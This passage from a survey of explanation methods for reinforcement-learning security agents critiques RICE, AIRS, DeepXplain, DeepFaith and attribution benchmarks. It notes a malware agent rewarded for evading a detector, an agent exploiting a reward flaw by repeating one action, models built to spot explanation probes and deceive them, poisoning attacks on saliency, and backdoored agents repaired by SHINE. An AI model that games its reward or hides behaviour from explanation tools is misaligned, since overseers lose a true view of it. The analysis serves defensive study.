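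Feature attribution might have helped here too. At the repeated attack, it could have shown whether the target's ownership affected the agent's choice. It would not have revealed the missing time penalty, because that is a property of the reward, not an input. But Yu and colleagues did not try attribution, so their case studies cannot show that step-level explanations are better for debugging. They also tested AIRS only on themselves and left studying whether it helps other people for future work. A fair test would give developers agents with known faults, let some use AIRS and others use attributions or plain replays, and compare how many in each group find the cause.

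### RICE

A later paper, *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), supplies one of the missing comparisons. It presents a method for improving an agent whose training has stalled, and shares three of its six authors with *AIRS*. *RICE* describes the earlier approach, used in *AIRS* and *StateMask*, as restarting training only from critical states, and argues that this makes agents overfit to those states.

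RICE mixes two kinds of starting point. In some training episodes, it runs the existing policy, uses a simplified version of StateMask to pick the most critical state, and resets the simulator to that state. The other episodes begin at the normal start. In both cases, the agent continues training with PPO and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$R'(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\big\|f(s_{t+1})-\hat f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

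Here *f* is a network with fixed random weights, and f̂ is a second network that learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is large there and shrinks as the agent visits them more. The weight λ sets how much exploration counts relative to the task.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots and four applications, including the second CAGE challenge, where they started from the winning defender. In the malware task, which differs from the one in AIRS, the agent has up to ten steps to alter a Windows program so that it evades a detector called MalConv. The table gives the results for the four applications. Higher scores are better in all four, and the malware score is the percentage of programs that evade detection.

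| Task | Before | More PPO training | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| CAGE 2 defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware mutation | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

The last two columns differ only in how RICE picks the states, so the difference between them shows how much the explanation contributes. In selfish mining, about two thirds of the improvement disappeared when the states were random. In network defence, random states made the agent worse than before, while critical ones made it better. The malware result is less certain, because the difference of 8.9 points is about as large as the standard deviations. On the whole, this is the best evidence in the literature that a step-level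 explanation can help improve a security agent.

The middle column is relevant to the AIRS driving experiment because it shows that restarting from critical states alone made both the driver and the network defender worse. In driving, it did much worse than ordinary further training. The driving task and the explanation method differed from those in AIRS, so this does not refute the jump from 80% to 100%, but it does mean that nobody should expect the same procedure to work elsewhere.

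In a separate run of the malware task, the original agent evaded the detector 33.8% of the time, and 38.8% after further ordinary training. After retraining from critical states alone, it succeeded in 50.8% of tests that began in such states but only 36.2% of those that began normally. Cheng and colleagues interpret this gap as overfitting. Some of it could arise because a partly altered program is easier to finish, and they do not report the original agent's success rate from the same states. Retraining from a mixture of the two kinds of start raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%. A good deal of RICE's success therefore comes from the mixture and the bonus, which need no explanation of the agent.

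### Improving an agent without finding its fault

RICE can improve an agent without anyone learning what was wrong with it. Its way of choosing states may even pass over serious mistakes. StateMask tries to keep the return unchanged, but the simplified mask tries to maximise it, with a small bonus for each intervention. Cheng and colleagues justify this by assuming that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy:

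$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^r}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\le 0\quad\text{for all } s$$

where π^r is the random policy. The AIRS case studies suggest that this assumption can fail. A random alternative raised the selfish miner's return in two states, and a random action rescued the trapped attacker. In states like these, the mask gains reward by replacing the action, so it would learn to mark them as unimportant.

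In practice the method can still pick out a moment that went wrong. In a driving episode that ended in a collision, it highlighted the earlier lane change that put the car in another vehicle's path, and the retrained agent took a different route. A random action during a lane change is usually dangerous, so the mask does not randomize the agent's action there, even if the policy also handles the moment badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a state may also be critical when the agent already acts perfectly there, and practising it is then of little use.

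They also tried other ways of choosing the states, including AIRS and Integrated Gradients, though only on the simulated robots. The returns were:

| Robot | Random | Integrated Gradients | AIRS | RICE's mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,648.98 | 3,653.24 | 3,654.49 | 3,663.91 |
| Walker2d | 3,969.64 | 3,972.15 | 3,976.35 | 3,982.79 |
| Reacher | −3.11 | −2.99 | −2.89 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,132.01 | 2,132.81 | 2,133.98 | 2,138.89 |

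The order is the same in all four tasks, which is unlikely to be pure chance. But Integrated Gradients improves on random selection by at most about one standard deviation, and for three of the robots the gain is around a thousandth of the return or less. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether an attribution method helps to repair agents, but it used the method to rank time steps and did not test whether knowing which inputs drove an action would help a developer.

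The largest improvement in the malware task came from tracing a fault in the agent's behavior to its reward. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes compressed a program with the same packing tool several times in a row. It earned a similar reward each time, but the mask marked only the first use as important. This led them to examine the reward, which compared the detector's current score with its score for the original program. If packing lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, the agent earns 0.2, and it earns another 0.2 for packing again even if the score stays at 0.7.

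Their other clue came from training rather than from an explanation. Further PPO training had helped less than they expected, and they found that many of the intermediate rewards were close to zero. They changed the reward to depend on the current and next states, multiplied the intermediate rewards by three and trained a new agent. It evaded the detector 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old reward and 57.5% after RICE. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. As in the CyberBattleSim case, the explanation led people to question the agent's behaviour, and they found the answer by reading the reward function.

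### Watching the agent learn

AIRS and RICE explain agents after training. *Unveiling the Black Box*, by Goel and colleagues, follows simulated attackers while they learn, in the hope that developers can intervene before a fault becomes established. The framework has a strategic layer, which tracks exploration and how much of the network the agent controls, and a tactical layer, which tracks Q-values and the experiences that change them most.

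An important signal in the tactical layer is the temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and the estimate that the next step suggests:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

A large error means that the outcome was far from what the neural network predicted. Prioritised experience replay, a common training technique, trains the neural network more often on steps with large errors. Goel and colleagues found that in computer networks of 100 and 500 machines, agents trained with this technique learned less steadily and ended with lower rewards than agents trained without it. In the largest computer network, the errors surged repeatedly in the middle of training. Goel and colleagues conclude that the technique kept training agents on misleading experiences.

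That is a plausible diagnosis and a useful warning. However, the reward curves already showed that the agents with prioritised replay did worse, so the signals added only a possible cause. Confirming it would take an intervention, such as limiting how often the network revisits those steps and checking whether learning recovers.

Goel and colleagues' evaluation of the explanations is partly circular. They count an explanation as effective if it helps identify events such as instability or convergence, but they define instability by the size and variation of the temporal-difference error, so the error will always reveal instability. Similarly, they divide each attack into an early and a late phase at the point where the agent controls half the machines, and report that cumulative rewards are higher in the late phase. Since the agent earns its rewards by capturing machines, this would be true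 of almost any attacker.

The Q-value charts could help more directly with debugging. They average each action's Q-value over the states where the agent tried it and show which action has the highest average. On the network of 500 machines, this was a probe that checks whether a machine runs Windows. A developer who saw that a pointless action had the highest average could suspect the reward, which might have exposed the faults in CyberBattleSim earlier. But a high average may only mean that the agent tends to try the action in favourable states, because a Q-value includes the value of the state. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework with practitioners.

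### Training a defender on its own explanations

*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) goes further and makes the explanation part of the training objective. Its agent defends a company network against attacks that unfold in stages, from reconnaissance to data theft. The agent receives a provenance graph, a record of which processes, files and connections affected which others. One neural network summarises the graph, another estimates the stage of the attack, and a PPO policy picks a response based on an internal summary *b* of what has happened so far.

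DeepXplain computes two sets of scores over the entries of *b*. One is a gradient attribution of the policy:

$$A_i=\left|\frac{\partial\pi(a_t|b_t)}{\partial b_t^{(i)}}\right|$$

The other comes from the parts of the graph that support the estimated attack stage, together with the stage probabilities themselves. Training penalises the squared distance between the two and rewards a "confidence" score for the explanation:

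$$J=J_{RL}-0.1\,\mathcal L_{align}+0.05\,\mathrm{Conf}$$

The aim is a policy that responds to the same evidence that identifies the attack. This is reasonable up to a point, but a good response may also depend on factors that don't indicate the attack's stage, such as how much disruption isolating a busy server would cause.

DeepXplain stopped 89.6% of attacks before a critical stage, while the same defender without explanations stopped 84.7%. F1, a combined measure of accuracy across the stages (1 is perfect), rose from 0.887 to 0.915. Removing the penalty lowered F1 to 0.900, and removing the confidence reward lowered it to 0.910. Phan and Bauschert conclude that the alignment makes the agent focus on causally relevant features.

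Their experiment shows the effect of adding the extra terms to the objective, but doesn't separate out the effect of what the explanations contain. Any additional penalty can make a network generalise better by limiting what it learns. To rule this out, they would have to train a defender to match random or shuffled scores and show that it does worse, much as RICE compared critical states with random ones. The results are averages over ten runs, but a difference of 0.005 is hard to judge without the spread between runs.

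The explanations' higher quality scores are also less informative than they seem. The confidence score rose from 0.71, for explanations added after training, to 0.86. Agreement between the policy's attribution and the evidence from the graph makes up 40% of this score, and the penalty trains the policy to increase that agreement. Another 40% is the share of total importance contained in the selected part of the graph, which the settings already require to be at least 90%. Fidelity in a separate deletion test also rose, from 0.62 to 0.79, but this compares explanations of two different policies, and deleting part of a provenance graph may create a history that could not have happened.

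### Turning explanations into incident reports

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) uses a language model to turn DeepXplain's output into a report for security analysts. The program converts the estimated stage, the selected part of the graph, the important times and the reason for the action into text fields, and instructs the model to use nothing else. It then splits the report into claims and calculates the share that match the evidence. If the share is below 0.8, the model rewrites the report.

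The average share of supported claims was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same language model without these constraints. The fall in unsupported claims from 0.32 to 0.08, which the paper lists as a further result, is the same measure subtracted from 1. Part of the improvement comes from discarding reports that score badly on the measure used for the final comparison. Without that check the share was still 0.86, so most of the gain has other causes. A simple template that copies its fields straight from the evidence scored only 0.72, which is puzzling and may mean that the matching procedure rejects some correct statements.

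All of these scores compare the report with DeepXplain's explanation, not with the defender's behaviour. Phan and colleagues count the stated reason for an action as correct if it agrees with the attribution, so a perfectly "faithful" report will repeat any mistake in the attribution. They expect the reports to help analysts respond faster, but they did not test this with analysts. Analysts might well find a wrong explanation more convincing in fluent prose than as a list of scores.

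## Stability, cost and tampering when there is an adversary

An analyst watching a live network may have minutes to decide whether an alert is real, and the intruder behind it may influence what the analyst sees. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues argue that explanations need more than accuracy under these conditions, and they propose six criteria. Yu and colleagues adopted three of them for AIRS.

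### The six criteria

*Descriptive accuracy* is a deletion test with zeros as the replacement values. For a sample *x*, it records the network's score for the class *c* it originally chose, without the *k* highest-ranked features:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x,f)=f(x\,|\,x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)_c$$

A small area under the curve is good, because the score should fall quickly as *k* grows.

*Descriptive sparsity* measures how many features get a score near zero. It matters because nobody can check hundreds of features by hand. For one malicious Android program, one method scored 14 features above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, while another scored 2,048 features above 0.2.

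*Completeness* means that the method returns a usable explanation for every possible input. Completeness matters in security because an attacker can look for inputs that the method fails to explain. Integrated Gradients has an unrelated property with the same name, which is that the scores add up to the change in output.

*Stability* means that repeated runs on the same input give the same top features. If T_i and T_j are the sets of *k* top features from two runs, their overlap is

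$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{k}$$

The last two criteria, *efficiency* and *robustness*, are less exact. A method is efficient if it produces explanations without delaying the expert's normal work, and robust if an attacker cannot alter an input so that the explanation no longer reflects the prediction.

### Results on classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published systems: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerabilities in C code. They compared three methods that use the network's weights with three that only query the network. Two of the six methods are new to this report. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total score constant. LEMNA, which was designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models around the input. The table gives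 averages over the four systems.

| Method | Reads the weights | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | Yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
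| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

(The paper's own summary gives LRP 0.05 seconds, but that is the sum of its four times, not their average.)

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, and these figures support that choice. But the perfect stability scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that always returned the same wrong ranking would also score 1. Integrated Gradients is deterministic, so it has to produce the same result when given the same network, input and baseline.

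The other three are unstable partly because they use too few altered inputs. On the Android system that reads raw bytecode, two runs of LIME shared on average only two of their top 50 features. LIME used 500 altered inputs, while the largest programs have more than 500,000 features. More altered inputs would probably improve stability, but each explanation would take longer.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also fail on completeness. They work by altering the input and measuring how the classification changes, so at least a few of the altered inputs must be classified differently from the original. Removing features from a harmless program rarely makes it look malicious, although removing suspicious features from malware often makes it look harmless. In one of the Android datasets, only 31% of harmless programs were classified as malicious in at least 5% of the trials. For one harmless program, SHAP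 returned only zeros.

None of the six methods passed on robustness, although Warnecke and colleagues judged this from earlier research and ran no attacks themselves.

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) later reached a similar conclusion in *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*. They applied explanation methods to anomalies in system logs, malicious PDF files and manipulated images. They judged methods that propagate the output back through the network, such as Integrated Gradients, to be effective in practice and consistently better than LIME, SHAP and occlusion.

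Their figures support this for Integrated Gradients but not for all back-propagation methods. Integrated Gradients scored 0.777 on faithfulness, which they measure by correlating the attribution scores with the drop in the output when the features change. LIME scored 0.217 and SHAP 0.171. However, the plain gradient, also a back-propagation method, came last with 0.105, and DeepLIFT, another one, scored slightly lower than occlusion (0.667 against 0.676).

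The stability results depend on the measure. When the input changed slightly, the scores from Integrated Gradients changed less than those from any other method. But Integrated Gradients ranked sixth out of eight on a second measure, which relates the change in the explanation to the change in the network's output.

Bhusal and colleagues also ran the test that randomises the network's weights, and one of their best results may be a failure. They define the result as the correlation between the attributions before and after randomisation, treat higher values as better, and report 0.994 for Integrated Gradients. The paper does not resolve whether that number really is the correlation, but if it is, the explanation hardly changed and the method failed the test.

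They also interviewed four security experts, who found that the explanations fitted poorly with their knowledge and did little to help them decide what to do. The log expert rejected an event that three methods had ranked first. The PDF expert would have discarded any method that did not put the position of images at the top. The experts were judging whether the explanations were plausible, which does not establish whether they were faithful to the model.

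### Which results should hold for agents

All of these models classify a fixed sample, and the classification does not affect later inputs. An agent's action changes what it observes next, so the accuracy results are relevant at most to how faithfully an explanation reflects the choice of action. Even there, the ranking of methods may not carry over, because setting a feature to zero in the Android data means that a program lacks some permission, which is common, while for an agent it may produce an input that the environment could never generate.

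The stability results should carry over to deep reinforcement learning agents when the analyst has the policy's weights. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline will return the same scores for the same policy and observation, while LIME's scores will vary with its random samples. LIME may vary less for agents with few inputs, but its overlap was only 0.446 even on the PDF classifier, which has just 135 features.

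Whether the completeness problem arises depends on which output the analyst explains. A DQN's Q-values are continuous, so LIME can fit them even if no alteration changes the chosen action. The problem returns if the analyst explains the choice itself, as a yes or no. If a defender restored a machine no matter which features LIME removed, the explanation would be empty, as it was for the harmless Android program.

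Efficiency changes most, because an episode needs one explanation per step. SHAP took 0.43 seconds for each PDF file. At that rate, explaining every step would take 43 seconds for a 100-step episode of network defence and about seven minutes for a 1,000-step drive. The methods that use the weights are much faster, but they are fastest when they process many samples at once. An analyst can process a recorded episode this way, but not a live one, because the next observation does not exist until the agent has acted.

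Explaining every step also produces too much to read, even if each explanation is sparse. Ten features for each of 1,000 steps makes 10,000 entries.

### Two sources of variation

Yu and colleagues found AIRS more stable than Integrated Gradients in their experiments, which seems to contradict the perfect score above. The results differ because they retrained the network that Integrated Gradients explained, a recurrent network that predicts the return, with a different random seed for each of ten runs. They then measured how much the steps' scores differed between each pair of runs.

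In this design, each training run starts from random weights and produces a somewhat different predictor, so even a deterministic method explains a different network each time. The method itself may also involve randomness. SmoothGrad adds random noise, and Yu and colleagues chose the baseline for Integrated Gradients at random.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad varied most, especially in driving and malware mutation, where episodes are long. The plain gradient, which makes no random choices, varied less on the same predictors. Much of the extra instability therefore probably came from the random choices, and an analyst can remove most of it by fixing the baseline or averaging over more noise samples. Fixing the baseline makes the result repeatable, but the result still depends just as much on which baseline is used.

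The variation from training is harder to remove, and it also affects models that don't predict the return. Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks to imitate two of their malware detectors, then compared LRP's explanations of the substitutes with those of the originals. The top ten features overlapped by about 0.7 for an Android detector and 0.55 for the PDF detector.

The two classifier studies happen to provide another example. Both trained a small network on the same collection of PDF features and explained it with Integrated Gradients. In the first, two counts of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations of malicious files. In the second, neither count was among the top ten features. Differences in training may have caused this, but the two teams may also have prepared the data differently. Someone who retrains a detector or an agent should still expect to need new explanations.

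AIRS also depends on a trained predictor. It was about as stable as the attention method and less stable than linear regression. Linear regression ranked first for stability, as expected, because it gives every episode the same explanation. But it did worse than random selection in the fidelity test on the random network, so a very stable method can still be useless.

The measure is questionable because it doesn't track whether two runs rank the steps in the same order. Yu and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two runs' scores and divide by the length of the episode. They mention no adjustment for the scale of the scores. If three steps score 5, 1 and 1 in one run and 10, 2 and 2 in the next, the distance before dividing is 7, although the ranking is the same. If they score 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and then 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, the distance before dividing is only 0.02, although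 a different step comes first. Attention weights add up to 1, so over 1,000 steps they can barely differ by this measure. The overlap between the two runs' top steps would be closer to what an analyst needs to know.

### The cost of an explanation

Yu and colleagues also timed the exhaustive search they had rejected as too slow, which tries a random action at every step. The search doesn't rely on a second model, whose predictions could be wrong, but it has to replay the episode once for every step. The last two columns are calculated from the times they report for 500 episodes.

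| Task | Training AIRS | 500 explanations with AIRS | Exhaustive search, 500 episodes | Exhaustive search, one episode | Number of episodes up to which the search is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish mining | 126 s | 18 s | 1,075 s | 2 s | 59 |
| Chain network | 174 s | 20 s | 7,690 s | 15 s | 11 |
| Random network | 424 s | 25 s | 13,525 s | 27 s | 15 |
| Malware mutation | 200 s | 25 s | 97,106 s | 194 s | 1 |
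| Driving | 765 s | 26 s | 512,176 s | 1,024 s | 0 |

For 500 driving episodes, the search takes almost six days, while AIRS takes 13 minutes. Yu and colleagues call the search's running time unacceptable even for selfish mining, where it takes 18 minutes for 500 episodes.

That judgement makes sense for someone who has to explain hundreds of episodes, but less for a developer who wants to understand one failure. In selfish mining, the search takes two seconds, while AIRS first needs two minutes of training. Even in driving, one episode takes 17 minutes by search and 13 by AIRS. A developer can usually spare the extra four minutes to measure the effects of actions directly instead of inferring them from a predictor.

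The search takes longer than the table suggests if the environment or the policy is partly random, because one replay per step is then not enough. With 20 replays per step, searching a driving episode would take nearly six hours. A developer can avoid most of this time by testing only the likely steps. A driving replay takes about one second, so ten replays at each of 20 candidate steps would take less than four minutes. The replays are also independent, so several processors can share them.

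The joint effects of actions at different steps remain impractical to measure in long episodes. A drive of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of steps, and trying random actions at every pair would take nearly six days.

The search is hard to use live, both because of its speed and because it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a company's network cannot do. Nobody would let a defender take random actions on that network just to produce an explanation, either. An analyst on duty therefore has to use a method that explains the recorded data as they are, and can test the explanation only later, in a simulator that may differ from the real network.

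The differences between the fast methods hardly matter by comparison. Integrated Gradients took ten times as long as AIRS to explain 500 drives, but still took only about half a second per drive.

### Tampering with explanations

An attribution depends on the agent's observation, and an intruder on the network produces part of that observation. Researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a classifier's input to make the explanation misleading without changing the prediction, or to cause a wrong prediction while the explanation still looks normal. LIME and SHAP can also be fooled by the model itself, because the inputs they generate look so unlike real data that a model designed to deceive can detect them and produce acceptable outputs only for those inputs.

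Warnecke and colleagues point out that such attacks need access to parts of the system, and that most were designed for images. A small change to a pixel goes unnoticed, whereas changing one instruction may stop a program from working. These constraints make attacks harder in security but don't guarantee that they will fail.

In 2020, researchers extended these attacks to saliency for reinforcement learning agents, including attacks that poison the model. When Yu and colleagues published AIRS, they knew of no other attack on explanations of such agents. They write that the 2020 work targets feature scores and cannot be applied to AIRS, but that AIRS may be vulnerable to poisoned training data, which they did not test. They also find it unclear what a realistic attack would look like, since the defender controls both the environment and the policy.

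Tampering is a minor concern for a developer who trains and explains an agent in a private simulator. It is a greater concern when the recorded episodes come from a live network, because the data AIRS learns from then includes the intruder's behaviour. Nobody has published an attack on AIRS, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because few people use it.

### Explanations that help an attacker

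An explanation can help an attacker even if nobody has tampered with it. In the PDF data of Warnecke and colleagues, JavaScript appears in 88% of malicious files and about 6% of harmless ones, and the explanations revealed how heavily the detector relied on it. A developer can conclude from this that the detector depends on too few clues, but an attacker would also learn what to hide. Bhusal and colleagues add that explanations can leak information about the training data, which for a network defender may include details of the company's systems.

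The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes attacks on agents that use feature scores to choose which observations to disturb, and step rankings to choose when interference does the most damage. They report that attacks guided by more faithful explanations are more effective. For step rankings this is almost true by definition, because an attacker who could force the agent's actions would do much the same as the fidelity experiments on EDGE and StateMask.

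An attacker with that much control over a network's defender has little need for a ranking. An attacker who can influence only the observations, and only briefly, has more to gain from knowing when the agent is vulnerable.

The same information helps defenders. EDGE examined games that an agent had lost to an opponent trained to confuse it. It identified the moments when the opponent's behaviour misled the agent, and hiding the opponent from the agent at those moments raised the agent's win rate considerably. Cheng and colleagues also describe SHINE, a 2024 method for agents with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. SHINE finds the steps at which the trigger is probably active, then looks for the features that drove the agent's decisions at those steps, and retrains the agent to ignore them. This repair needs both step rankings and feature scores, so keeping them secret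 from everyone would have prevented it.

An operator should therefore restrict access to a defender's explanations in the same way as access to its weights. An analyst who does have access should not close an alert because the explanation looks harmless. Rerunning a deterministic method will return the same manipulated scores, and a second attribution method may also produce misleading scores if it uses the same observation. A written report like DeepFaith's would only repeat the manipulated scores in prose. The analyst should compare the observation with evidence that the intruder could not have altered, such as logs stored on a separate machine, before examining how the agent used it.
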